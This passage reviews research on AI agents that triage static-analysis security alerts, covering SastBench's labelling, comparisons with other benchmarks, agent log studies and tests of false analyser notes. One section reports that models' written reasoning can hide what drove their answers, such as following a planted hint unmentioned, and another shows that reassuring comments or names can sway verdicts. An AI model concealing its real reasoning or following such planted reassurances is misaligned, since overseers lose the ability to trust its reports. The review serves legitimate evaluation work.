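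A labelling rule based on CVEs would produce this pattern even if the agents read the code correctly. A page that loads a script without an integrity check fits the scanner's description, but hardly anyone would register a CVE for it. Under Xiong and Zhang's rule for real projects, where an alert is true if it describes the code accurately, many of these verdicts might count as correct. The models may also exaggerate minor departures from good practice. Only a manual review of the entries could show how much the labelling rule and the models each contribute to the pattern.

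### Real cases that a scanner might miss

The 299 real cases have a different weakness: many of them would probably never appear in a list of alerts. Feiglin and Dar took them from CVE records without requiring that Semgrep or any other scanner had flagged them, and scanners often miss naturally occurring vulnerabilities. Their worked example is an open redirect, a flaw that sends users to an outside website. It exists because a check in the code fails to cover one form of address.

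SastBench's retention rate therefore measures how often an agent recognises a published vulnerability when pointed to the affected lines, not how many real alerts a filter would preserve in practice. That task may be harder than ordinary triage, since pattern-matching scanners tend to flag code that looks dangerous, while the code behind a CVE may look harmless until someone notices that a check misses a case.

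Because the two classes come from different sources, a program might also separate them without understanding the code. Feiglin and Dar checked this by training simple text classifiers on about three-quarters of the data and testing them on 603 entries from other repositories.

| Classifier | Removal | Retention | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small neural network | 88% | 39% | 0.26 |
| Keep if any of three classifiers says so | 77% | 56% | 0.24 |
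| Logistic regression | 80% | 47% | 0.21 |
| Majority vote of three classifiers | 89% | 34% | 0.21 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 95% | 17% | 0.15 |

The small neural network scored well above every agent, and even the weakest classifier matched the best agent. The combination in the second row kept 56% of the real vulnerabilities and removed 77% of the false alarms, compared with 58% and 65% for the best agent. The fields that Feiglin and Dar list for an entry contain names, line numbers and the programming language but no source code, so the classifiers apparently worked without reading the code.

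Feiglin and Dar interpret the result as limited success and conclude that superficial differences can't reliably separate the classes. That is fair in absolute terms, because an MCC of 0.26 is low, but the agents scored far lower. Superficial clues therefore predicted SastBench's labels better than the agents' investigations did, although the classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. Nothing suggests that the agents used the same clues. The danger is that a filter trained on SastBench could beat every published score by recognising where an entry came from. *Trusting the Tool* notes that earlier machine-learning filters for scanner alarms had benefited from data leakage in their tests.

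### The case for building a benchmark this way

Feiglin and Dar's main defence is that no better source exists at this scale. To collect both real vulnerabilities and false alarms from a scanner's output, someone would first have to triage it. Some other datasets use the repaired version of vulnerable code as the harmless example, but a repair can be incomplete, and the added check may reveal the answer. An automatic method also allows regular updates with vulnerabilities newer than the latest models' training data.

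They also argue that the false alarms probably include few real flaws. They used a simple scanner that mostly reports harmless code, removed findings near known vulnerabilities, and expect any remaining flaws to be less severe than published CVEs. When they read a handful of the entries that every model had judged wrongly, they found the labels correct. The critical flaw in WeGIA and Dar's later analysis of the PHP repository weaken this argument.

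Feiglin and Dar's best statistical argument is that stronger models tended to have both higher precision and higher recall. Better models would gain nothing if the labels were pure noise, so the labels must contain some information about real vulnerabilities. But this doesn't establish how much of the gap between 0.148 and a perfect score is due to the agents' mistakes. Feiglin and Dar acknowledge that heuristic labels are a limitation and recommend using SastBench alongside other tests.

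### Reruns with newer models

One of the four agents in Dar's rerun used a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. It gave the verdict "vulnerable" in 63% of a sample of 300 runs, more often than the other three. About 89% of SastBench's entries are false alarms, so by dismissing only 37% of entries, Gemini 3 Pro could remove at most about 42% of the false alarms, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools in the original test. Its overall performance may still have improved, because Dar does not report how many real vulnerabilities it kept.

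shmulc got much higher scores from two open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and Hy3 from Tencent. Each judged 165 entries from a single prompt that contained a short stretch of code around the flagged lines. GLM-5.2 had an MCC of 0.62 and Hy3 had 0.70. The post includes an affiliate link to the service that ran the models, and its author's employer sells a triage product.

The relabelling favoured the models because shmulc reviewed only the 36 entries on which at least one model disagreed with SastBench's label. An entry that the models and the benchmark had all judged wrongly would have stayed wrong. The review raised the number of real cases from 15 to 19, but corrected labels can't explain the whole improvement. Each model disagreed with at most 36 of the original labels, so it agreed with at least 78% of them, while the best setup in the original test agreed with 64%.

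Newer models are one possible reason, and the prompt is another. shmulc told the models that real scanners are noisy and that most alerts are false positives, then listed the usual reasons, such as input that no attacker controls. Neither of Feiglin and Dar's prompts warned about the share of false alarms. Without that warning, a model may assume that an entry is about as likely to be real as false, and keep far too many. The sample could also have been easier than the full benchmark, particularly if it contained fewer entries from the PHP repository.

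On the 15 hand-picked entries, shmulc also compared how models did with a short stretch of code, with the whole file, and as agents with access to the repository. GLM-5.2 did best with the short stretch, keeping 7 of 8 real vulnerabilities and removing 6 of 7 false alarms. GLM-5.2 and Hy3 did worse when given more code, while Llama 3.3, an older model, improved. In one case, Hy3 correctly identified a real flaw from the short stretch, but as an agent it changed its verdict after finding a helper function whose name suggested that it made archive files safe. Fifteen entries are far too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Feiglin and Dar's finding that Gemini kept more real vulnerabilities without tools.

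### How other test sets get their labels

SastBench is the largest real-code test set that researchers have used for triage agents, and the only one whose false alarms are both selected and labelled fully automatically.

| Test set | Real / false | Who or what decided the labels |
|---|---:|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | 1,415 / 1,325 | The people who wrote the programs |
| OpenVuln, from ZeroFalse | 23 / 35 | Comparison with later fixes |
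| Vul4J sample | 19 / 31 | Mostly one annotator, with fixes settling two alerts |
| OSS-Fuzz sample | 28 / 22 | Two annotators |
| Kernel-driver warnings | 40 / 160 | Earlier case analyses, rechecked by hand |
| SastBench | 299 / 2,438 | CVE records for the real cases, no CVE for the rest |
| VEX-Bench | 22 / 53 | Five annotators, with a second review of each case |

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), from Purdue University and Red Hat, is the newest test in the table and covers a related problem. Its test cases are alerts that a software project uses a library with a known vulnerability. The agent has to decide whether the vulnerability really affects the project, for example by checking whether the project ever calls the vulnerable part of the library. The agent may search the web for a description of the vulnerability, but the answers are not online.

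The five annotators first labelled the same 15 cases independently. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.667. After settling their differences, they divided up the remaining cases, spending about 30 minutes on each. A second reviewer confirmed 88.3% of the initial labels, and discussion settled the rest.

Agents did far better on these cases. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, removed about 96% of the false alarms and kept 73% of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, removed about 89% and kept 88%. Both results correspond to an MCC of about 0.74. Shi and colleagues ran each agent three times, and the share of real vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 kept varied by about 9 percentage points, or two of the 22. They did not test prompting a model once without tools, so the benefit of the tools is unknown.

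Labels can also come from working attacks. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, collected 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications and verified an exploit for each. Some were already present in demonstration software, and the team planted the others with the help of AI models. All five authors work for Snyk, whose scanner was part of the test. The task was to find vulnerabilities in whole applications, so there are no labelled false alarms and the results don't measure removal rates.

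That study provides direct evidence against treating unlisted findings as false. The AI tools reported at least seven real vulnerabilities missing from the carefully prepared list. Tal and colleagues therefore describe their precision figures as lower bounds. The same caution applies to SastBench, because its real cases are limited to those that people happened to report.

An agent can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, for example by remembering a public advisory without reading the code. *VulContextBench* (2026) therefore scores which pieces of code an agent retrieves and cites when it judges whether a code change introduces a vulnerability.

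Deshapriya and colleagues point out that companies and project teams disagree about which warnings are worth acting on. The same alert can therefore deserve different labels in different places, and no labelling method can remove this problem. They addressed it by including established coding standards in the task, which gave the models a set of rules to apply. SastBench gave its agents no comparable definition of a real vulnerability, although its labels depended on whether a CVE existed.

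### Why the scores are so much lower than elsewhere

The proportion of false alarms explains little of the gap in MCC between SastBench and the OWASP Benchmark. About 89% of SastBench's entries are false alarms, while the OWASP Benchmark is almost evenly balanced. On a balanced set, the best SastBench agent's rates would give an MCC of about 0.23 instead of 0.148. SWE-agent removed 94% of false alarms and kept 78% of real vulnerabilities on the OWASP programs, and those rates would still give an MCC of about 0.64 at SastBench's proportions.

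Weak models aren't the main explanation either. ZeroFalse also tested two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and both had retention rates of 100% on its alerts from real Java projects. With the basic agent on SastBench, those rates fell to 57% and 54%, although both models removed a larger share of the false alarms than they had in ZeroFalse.

That fall is plausibly due to where the real cases came from. In ZeroFalse's set, CodeQL had flagged every real vulnerability, and the prompt included CodeQL's trace. SastBench's agents received a location and a CWE number for vulnerabilities that a scanner may never have flagged. Most of these agents also had far less guidance in their prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the prompts.

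Programming language may also matter, since ZeroFalse and the OWASP Benchmark contain only Java, whereas SastBench includes large amounts of PHP and JavaScript as well as less common languages. Feiglin and Dar do not break down the scores by language, and the doubtful labels in the PHP repository would distort any such comparison.

Differences of this size also occur between test sets with better labels. GPT-5.5 in Codex did much better on VEX-Bench than on the kernel-driver warnings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, where it removed 78% of the false alarms and kept 55% of the bugs. People had checked the labels in both sets, so much of that gap probably comes from how hard the cases were and what the agents had to decide.

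## What the agents' logs show about successes and errors

An agent's log records the files it opened, the commands it ran and the reasons it gave, so it can help explain why the agent did better or worse than a single prompt. Xiong and Zhang read the logs for three groups of alerts from the OWASP Benchmark: alerts that SWE-agent judged correctly and the single prompt did not, false alarms that agents failed to dismiss, and alerts on which DeepSeek Chat did worse as an agent.

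Each group contains runs selected by outcome, so the counts describe what happened in those successes and failures but can't show how often a particular habit, such as opening a second file, leads to a correct verdict.

### How many verdicts changed

In 256 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 called a harmless program vulnerable with the single prompt but correctly dismissed the alert in SWE-agent. Overall, SWE-agent dismissed only about 220 more false alarms than the single prompt, so it must have gotten about 35 wrong that the single prompt got right.

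Xiong and Zhang found 145 alerts that DeepSeek Chat judged correctly with the prompt but wrongly with SWE-agent. SWE-agent left only about 25 more false alarms than the prompt did, so the model must have used it to judge correctly about 120 other alerts that it had misjudged with the prompt.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms the prompt failed to dismiss | about 305 | about 148 |
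| Of these, corrected by SWE-agent | 256 | about 120 |
| New errors by SWE-agent | about 35 | 145 |

The approximate figures come from the published rates and assume that SWE-agent made all 145 of DeepSeek's new errors. On that assumption, the agent corrected just over 80% of the prompt's errors with both models. The models differed in how many new errors they made once they had tools.

Some of these verdicts might have changed even without tools. Xiong and Zhang set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, but note that results are still not fully repeatable.

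### What SWE-agent did when it was right

Of the 256 corrected alerts, 126 concerned weak randomness, 35 command injection and 20 cross-site scripting. The median run took 11 steps and opened two files. SWE-agent read a file other than the flagged one in 51.2% of the cases and cited such a file in 25.0%.

Xiong and Zhang's summary describes the 51.2% as cases "relying on evidence from non-target files". That is too strong, because an agent can open a file that has no effect on its verdict. The 25.0% is a more cautious estimate, though an agent may use a file without citing it.

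In the other 125 or so cases, SWE-agent read only the flagged file, which the single prompt already contained, so missing code can't explain the prompt's errors there. This agrees with the experiment on C and C++ alerts, where adding the agent's files to a single prompt did not raise the removal rate.

An agent can find the right code and still reach the wrong verdict. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and two agents on real vulnerabilities in which the relevant statements had been marked. The agents found more than 85% of the relevant code both when they detected a vulnerability and when they missed it. Their task was to detect vulnerabilities, not to judge alerts, but both tasks require finding the relevant code and then interpreting it correctly.

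Reading a helper class, as in BenchmarkTest00866, was one of four patterns that Xiong and Zhang identified in the successful runs. Another was evaluating a condition that seems to vary but always has the same result. In BenchmarkTest00105, a database query contains either fixed text or text from a cookie, depending on whether 7 × 18 + 106 is greater than 200. The sum is 232, so the program always uses the fixed text. With the single prompt, the model assumed that the cookie's text could reach the query and reported SQL injection. SWE-agent did the arithmetic and dismissed the alert.

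SWE-agent often does such calculations with a one-line Python command. But all the numbers in BenchmarkTest00105 were in the flagged file, and a model can multiply 7 by 18 without a tool. The agent succeeded because it checked the condition, so an instruction to evaluate every fixed condition might also help a model that gets only a single prompt. The fixed text also reads "This_should_always_happen", a hint that production code is unlikely to contain.

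BenchmarkTest01022 is better evidence that tools help. The alert concerns weak cryptography. The program reads the name of its encryption method from a setting called cryptoAlg2 and falls back to AES in ECB mode if the setting is missing. ECB mode encrypts identical blocks of text identically, which reveals patterns. With the single prompt, the model assumed that the program used the fallback. The flagged file doesn't contain the setting's value, but SWE-agent opened the configuration file and found that cryptoAlg2 specifies a different mode, CCM, so the fallback never applies.

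SWE-agent also wrote that no attacker controls the text the program encrypts. This is true but irrelevant, because a weak cipher is weak whatever text it encrypts. An agent that relied on such reasoning would dismiss real weaknesses too, and SWE-agent did dismiss 98 of the 127 real cases of weak cryptography. The inspection did not cover the logs of those 98 cases, so it can't show whether this reasoning caused the dismissals.

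The fourth pattern was to write and run a small program that reproduces the doubtful code. SWE-agent tried this in only 4 of the 256 cases (1.6%). In one of them, BenchmarkTest00265, it wrote a short Java test to see which item remains after a series of changes to a list. The test never ran because the environment had no Java compiler, so the agent must have reached its correct verdict by reading the code. Xiong and Zhang suggest that working tests could improve results further, but their study offers almost no evidence of this.

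These example programs show what an agent can do, but none belongs to the weak-randomness class, which accounted for nearly half of the corrected alerts. They therefore explain little of the agent's largest single gain.

### Why agents kept false alarms

Xiong and Zhang also examined 103 runs in which an agent failed to dismiss a false alarm. The sample includes 59 alerts that both OpenHands and SWE-agent judged wrongly. The researchers also looked specifically at two classes with many failures, weak cryptography (47 cases) and insecure cookies (10 cases). Because the sample favours these classes, the proportions below do not apply to agents' errors in general. The counts for the three kinds of error add up to 117, which suggests that some runs contained more than one kind.

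The agents' most common error in the two classes was to assess a different flaw from the one in the alert. In all 47 cases of weak cryptography, the program prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to an error, into its web response if encryption fails. The agents treated this as confirmation of the alert. A stack trace can reveal internal details to users, but it is unrelated to the strength of the cipher. In 7 of the 10 cookie cases, the alert was about the missing "Secure" setting, but the agents reported that a user could insert line breaks into the cookie's value and so alter the server's response.

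The model made the same mistake with the single prompt in BenchmarkTest01022, where it cited a stack trace as well as the fallback cipher, so the error does not require an agent loop. The answer format also contributes to the error because it leaves no room to report a problem other than the one in the alert.

Agents also treated departures from good practice as vulnerabilities. In 4 of the 10 cookie cases, their only objection was that the cookie lacked SameSite, a setting that limits when a browser sends a cookie with requests from other websites. Security guides recommend the setting, but the agents did not work out how anyone could attack these programs, whose inputs were fixed. In 12 of the 47 cryptography cases, they objected to a weak algorithm that the program never runs. SWE-agent had ruled out the same kind of danger in BenchmarkTest01022, so the errors came more from inconsistent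 checking than from a lack of ability.

In four cross-site scripting cases, both agents saw a text-formatting function next to code that writes to a web page and reported a vulnerability without looking further. This combination often occurs in injection flaws, but here the program had already converted the text into a harmless form.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency among models without tools. Six models judged 1,468 functions, mostly for memory errors in C and C++. All six wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, while they all missed only 37 real vulnerabilities. In 32.3% of 777 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, the models made exactly the same reasoning errors on both, apparently because they reacted to the code's general appearance rather than the flaw.

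Checking one model's verdict with another helps less when both make the same errors. Feiglin and Dar also found that the models in their basic agent tended to be either all correct or all wrong on a given SastBench entry. Some SastBench labels are doubtful, which may explain some of these shared errors, but the 59 cases that OpenHands and SWE-agent both got wrong involved programs whose flaws are known.

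### DeepSeek Chat's scope drift

Xiong and Zhang attribute DeepSeek Chat's 145 new errors to what they call scope drift, in which the model starts by checking one alert and ends up looking for any vulnerability in the program. Each time, it changed a correct dismissal into a report of a vulnerability. That pattern alone proves little, because all the programs were harmless and any wrong verdict would have been a report of a vulnerability, so the reasons in the logs are more informative.

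In BenchmarkTest00054, for example, the model responded to a cross-site scripting alert by raising problems with error messages and cookie settings. In BenchmarkTest00089, DeepSeek correctly dismissed an insecure-cookie alert with the single prompt. As an agent, it speculated about line breaks in the server's response and reported a vulnerability, much as Claude's agents did in the cookie cases. In BenchmarkTest00225, it treated an ordinary error that the program passes to the web server as a possible resource leak, denial of service and information disclosure.

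The results by class support this explanation. SWE-agent's removal rate with DeepSeek fell so far on weak cryptography and insecure cookies that, if all 145 errors are SWE-agent's, at least 99 must come from these two classes. Both classes are small, and their programs contain other things to criticise. With the same model, OpenHands' removal rate fell by 69 points for weak cryptography and 68 for cookies. Aider had no such losses, so the drift appeared only in the two frameworks that let the model keep investigating.

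Longer investigation is probably not the whole cause. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) compared verdicts on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Both plain models and agents tended to over-analyse the repaired code, speculating about the added protection and reporting problems that did not exist. But the agents were better at telling the two versions apart. More investigation can therefore improve a model's judgement even when the model tends to speculate, as DeepSeek's roughly 120 corrected alerts also suggest.

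### A real vulnerability dismissed because of a name

All the errors above left a false alarm on the list. Dismissing a real vulnerability is a more serious error, and Feiglin and Dar describe one case in detail. It involves *CVE-2025-54793*, the open redirect in SastBench, where the check for internal addresses misses one form that browsers treat as external.

Two agents judged this entry using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools, one with the one-sentence prompt and the other with the expert prompt. The agent with the one-sentence prompt saw that the value came from a function that splits up web addresses and that the variable was called "pathname". It assumed, without checking, that a value with this name could only be a path within the site, and it dismissed the entry. The agent with the expert prompt read the patterns that define an internal address, found the gap and kept the entry.

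The first agent had access to the decisive code, but it assumed that a programmer's label described the value correctly, much as Hy3 had trusted the name of a helper function in shmulc's test. The expert prompt's instruction to check that a protection covers every case guards against this shortcut.

Feiglin and Dar present the case as an example of what better instructions can do, and the two explanations are consistent with that. But across SastBench the expert prompt mainly made Claude more reluctant to dismiss anything, which makes an agent right about more real vulnerabilities even if it doesn't read the code more closely. One pair of logs isn't enough to tell whether closer reading or greater reluctance explains the difference.

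### Stated reasons and actual causes

All of these accounts take the agents' explanations more or less at face value. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. They note that the tool results show what information the agent had and the log shows what it did, but neither establishes "what the model internally relied on".

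A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work in the review found that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. However, there is evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A calculation like the one in BenchmarkTest00105 may therefore be more trustworthy than a general remark that some code looks safe, though nobody has tested this on alerts.

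Models often reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten models, 30.3% of correct verdicts on real vulnerabilities and their fixes rested on flawed reasoning. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified one function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the flawed line as good practice, so a developer who followed its explanation would have repaired the wrong code.

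Lu and colleagues sorted the flawed explanations into 12 types, several of which resemble the errors in the agents' logs. These include mistaking a superficial feature for the cause of a vulnerability, building an implausible attack on weak clues, and starting from a false assumption, as the agent did with "pathname". When the prompt named the kind of weakness to look for, the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasoning fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. This suggests that a narrower question helps a model focus on the relevant issue, although the agents in Xiong and Zhang's tests still strayed from the weakness named in the alert.

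Hu and colleagues found reasoning errors about as often behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. Their automatic checks count omissions and contradictions as well as false statements, so an explanation can fail them even if it identifies the right flaw. If the result also holds for agents, anyone who reads only the failed runs will see certain errors that look like causes of failure but are just as common in successful runs. Xiong and Zhang do not report how often their three kinds of error occurred in successful runs.

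A stronger test is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the answer changes. *DataTrace* (2026) did this with agents that trace faults in data systems, replacing decisive evidence with an access-restricted notice just before an agent would first have seen it. Of 17 answers that had been correct and apparently well grounded, only 2 changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, and the pilot was too small and too loosely controlled to give a reliable rate. But it does show that an agent can open the right evidence and give the right answer without that answer depending on the evidence.

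## Experiments on checking the model's evidence and verdict

Another way to test how a model uses evidence is to give it false information about the code and see whether it detects the error. Researchers can also have a second model call or a conventional program check the verdict and make the final decision.

### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested how models use a static analyser's findings. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset. Each pair contains the same function before and after a vulnerability was fixed. They ran 16,572 audits using eleven model configurations from four vendors. In each audit, a model judged whether one function was vulnerable, without using tools or seeing the rest of the program.

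In most audits, the model also received notes from an analyser that Liu and Gao wrote for the study. Each note names an operation that can go wrong, such as reading from an array. It lists the conditions that always hold when the program reaches that operation, for example "the index is below 16". It also lists any concerns, which are things the function doesn't guarantee, for example "nothing stops the index from being negative".

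The fix shows which check the vulnerable function lacked, so Liu and Gao could write false notes about that check. In the false notes, Liu and Gao claimed either that the vulnerable function already contained the check (a false reassurance) or that the fixed function had no effective check (a false alarm). A careful reader could refute either claim from the function's own code. For comparison, the same models judged the same functions with true notes about the same operations.

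True notes hardly improved accuracy. Showing a model everything the analyser had found raised it by two percentage points, with a 95% range of about −3 to +7. Notes about only the operations near the fix raised it by 4 to 6 points, also within the range of chance. Liu and Gao suggest that these notes helped by directing the model to the right operation, since the facts were already visible in the code. The same-files experiment by Xiong and Zhang also suggested this.

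The table shows how false notes affected the first four configurations. The two middle columns give the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, which corresponds to retention. The last two columns give the share of fixed functions that it cleared, which corresponds to removal.

| Underlying model | Flagged, true notes | Flagged, false reassurance | Cleared, true notes | Cleared, false alarm |
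|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With falsely reassuring notes, DeepSeek Chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had flagged with true notes, and flagged only one that it had missed with true notes. In a later round with seven more models, four lost between 13 and 19 points. Notes that raised false alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations. DeepSeek Chat even cleared more of the fixed functions with these notes, because a claim that a check was missing led it to look for the check and find it.

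DeepSeek Flash and Qwen Plus seem immune to false reassurance, but they also flagged most of the fixed functions. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will find most real flaws whatever the notes say. To reduce this effect, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Reassurance shift = share judged safe with false reassurance − share judged safe with true notes
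- Alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with a false alarm − share judged vulnerable with true notes
- Asymmetry = reassurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero means models follow both kinds of false note equally. The seven later models had an average reassurance shift of +0.11 and an average alarm shift of −0.06. Their asymmetry was +0.16 after rounding (95% range 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao fixed this hypothesis and its analysis before running those models, but published the record only afterwards.

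The models' answers suggest that the two kinds of note had such different effects because false reassurances often went unchecked. In the ordinary audits, DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false reassurances, so it could usually tell that a reassurance was false when it checked.

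In the same test, DeepSeek Chat also refuted 45% of the true concerns and confirmed only 31%. This is worrying for triage because a scanner's alert, like a concern, is often a claim that a protection is missing. A model that rejects so many accurate claims of this kind could be a dangerous filter even if it removed many false alarms.

### How far the result applies to agents

Liu and Gao did not test agents, which could open another file or run a search to check a doubtful claim. Most of the functions were at most 150 lines long, and the false notes came from an artificial source. The losses of 11 or 19 points therefore can't be used as estimates for an agent working in a repository.

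But these models already had the code that refuted the claim, and often accepted the claim anyway. Access to more files doesn't help if a model accepts the claim without checking them. Two agents in the SastBench tests made similar errors when they relied on a variable called "pathname" and a helper function with a reassuring name. It is therefore plausible that agents, too, examine an alert more critically than a statement that the code is safe. Such statements can reach an agent through comments, names or the output of another analysis tool.

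Other studies also find that text around the code can sway a model's verdict, but their results conflict.

### Checking each note in a separate call

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making models more careful with the notes. The method that worked best at first was rewording each reassurance as a claim that the model still had to verify. On 83 vulnerable functions, this raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false reassurance from 64% to 82%. On 66 other functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. The first result looked strong partly because Liu and Gao had used the same functions to pick the best of several prompts and to score it.

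They then developed further methods on one set of functions and tested the best one once on 300 new pairs. This method calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model compares each note with the code, quotes the deciding line, and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it judges the function using the remaining notes and a separate list of the refuted ones.

Under false reassurance, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. It found 23 vulnerable functions it had missed before and missed 6 it had found. With true notes, its accuracy did not change. Qwen Plus improved from 78% to 84% under false reassurance, but lost 5 points on vulnerable functions when the notes were true. Both changes could be due to chance. The new pairs had no false notes on fixed functions, so there is no removal rate to compare with the gain in detection.

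The form of the correction also affected detection. During development, leaving out the refuted notes raised detection by 6 points, while listing them as contradicted raised it by 13. Printing the source line next to each note did not help, even where the line plainly contradicted the note.

The first call's task is easier than triage. The call receives one specific claim and the code that determines whether it is true, whereas a reviewer of a complete verdict also has to find what the first call missed.

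### A second opinion on the whole verdict

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured the effect of having models review their own findings. They ran 24 combinations of models and agent software on a production TypeScript codebase. Each agent first searched for vulnerabilities and other bugs, then rechecked every finding in a new session with a slightly different prompt.

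The models rejected 1,232 reports at this second step. Later review found that 680 of these reports were correct, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain. More than half of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but many did no harm because the model had kept another report of the same problem. After removing duplicates, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and completely lost 455, a retention rate of about 90%.

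After the recheck, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the remaining security findings, depending on the model, were still false, uncertain or impossible to confirm. The study doesn't give a removal rate, and its findings came from agents instead of a scanner, but it shows that a second session with the same model can discard many valid findings.

Adding more reviewers may not solve this, because they can all make the same error. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in which all ten reviewing agents confirmed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test then showed that the vulnerability did not exist. In another project, the agents unanimously rejected a flaw that later received a CVE number.

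These are two cases from one person's work, and Agarwal points out that filtering scanner alerts is a different problem. A scanner follows fixed rules, so a model that judges its alerts at least works differently from the scanner. When one model reviews another, both may have learned the same mistaken patterns from similar training data.

Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026), in *Beyond QASecClaw*, varied the number of reviewers. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, eight warnings about null pointers in Java programs, four of them real. The prompt included a conventional verification tool's result for each program. Over three runs, the model dismissed all 12 harmless cases, but also 11 of the 12 real ones. Five calls with different specialist roles and a majority vote gave the same totals.

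Increasing the number of calls from 1 to 50 used 49 times as many tokens, but the model was still not a useful filter. The experiment is poor evidence about current agents because it tested a 7-billion-parameter model on eight closely related programs. However, the prompt always contained the correct answer, and a simple program that read the tool's result judged all eight warnings correctly.

### Letting a program rule out the error

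In EVIDENT, the system for Android kernel drivers, a model writes a small program, the harness, and a static analyser makes the decision. The team behind *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* chose this division because analysing the complete kernel precisely enough would cost too much, while analysing the flagged line alone would leave out necessary context. The procedure has five steps:

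1. The scanner's warning supplies the place where untrusted input enters, the route the value takes and the operation that may fail.
2. The model looks up definitions in the kernel source and writes the harness. It chooses the function at which the analysis will start and creates the objects that this function needs.
3. The harness must let every relevant numeric input take any value that its type can hold. The model may not choose a narrower range.
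4. Automatic checks look for inputs that the harness has narrowed, a flagged operation that the analysis never reaches, and steps on the route that it skips. If a check fails, the model gets the result and can repair the harness.
5. Frama-C/Eva, the analyser, considers all possible runs of the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness has passed the checks and Eva has ruled out the error. It keeps all other warnings, including those for which the analysis runs out of time.

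The third step prevents an error like the one in the driver that accepts negative values. A model could reasonably assume that the value is between 0 and 16, as it would be in normal use, and write that range into the harness. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the real driver has one.

The researchers tested how much each restriction matters by running three weaker versions on the same 200 warnings, all with GPT-5.5.

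| Version | False alarms removed | Confirmed bugs kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model chooses input values, no checks on the harness | 116 of 160 (72.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Full range of inputs, no checks on the harness | 99 of 160 (61.9%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Full range and checks, but the model decides | 98 of 160 (61.3%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Complete system, where Eva decides | 102 of 160 (63.8%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

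When the model chose the inputs, it removed the most false alarms but hid nine real bugs, eight of them because it had made an input range too narrow. Most of the improvement in keeping real bugs therefore came from a simple rule about inputs, and the checks caught the one remaining error.

In the third version, GPT-5.5 received the finished harness, Eva's results and access to the kernel source, and then gave its own verdict. It removed four fewer false alarms than the complete system and dismissed four of the 40 real bugs. In three of these, it made a mistake about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it decided that the operation was safe and disregarded Eva's alarm. Four bugs is a small difference, but relying on the model's judgement did not remove more false alarms in return.

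Al Mamun and colleagues found a similar problem with their small model. Without help, the model gave an average of 12.7 correct verdicts and 1 wrong one on 32 Java tasks, and left the rest undecided. When they added the raw output of a verification tool, correct verdicts rose to 22 and wrong ones to 7. A program that combined the tool's result with a test run gave 26 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and left 6 undecided. The program had an advantage because the model did not see the test result.

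EVIDENT also depends less on a strong model than BugLens, in which the model makes the final decision.

| Underlying model | EVIDENT removal | EVIDENT retention | BugLens removal | BugLens retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 100% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 100% | 79% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49% | 100% | 18% | 90% |

Weaker models often failed to produce an acceptable harness. EVIDENT kept the warning in these cases, which gave reviewers more work but did not hide any bugs. This happened for 47 of the 200 warnings with GPT-5.4 mini and for one with GPT-5.5.

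One warning shows why a weak model can do better in this role. The driver checks a list's length and then copies the list into an array. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini worked out that it had to compare the maximum length with the array's size, but it never looked up the two numbers, which are both 18, so it kept a false alarm. In EVIDENT, the same model built a working harness, and Eva made the comparison.

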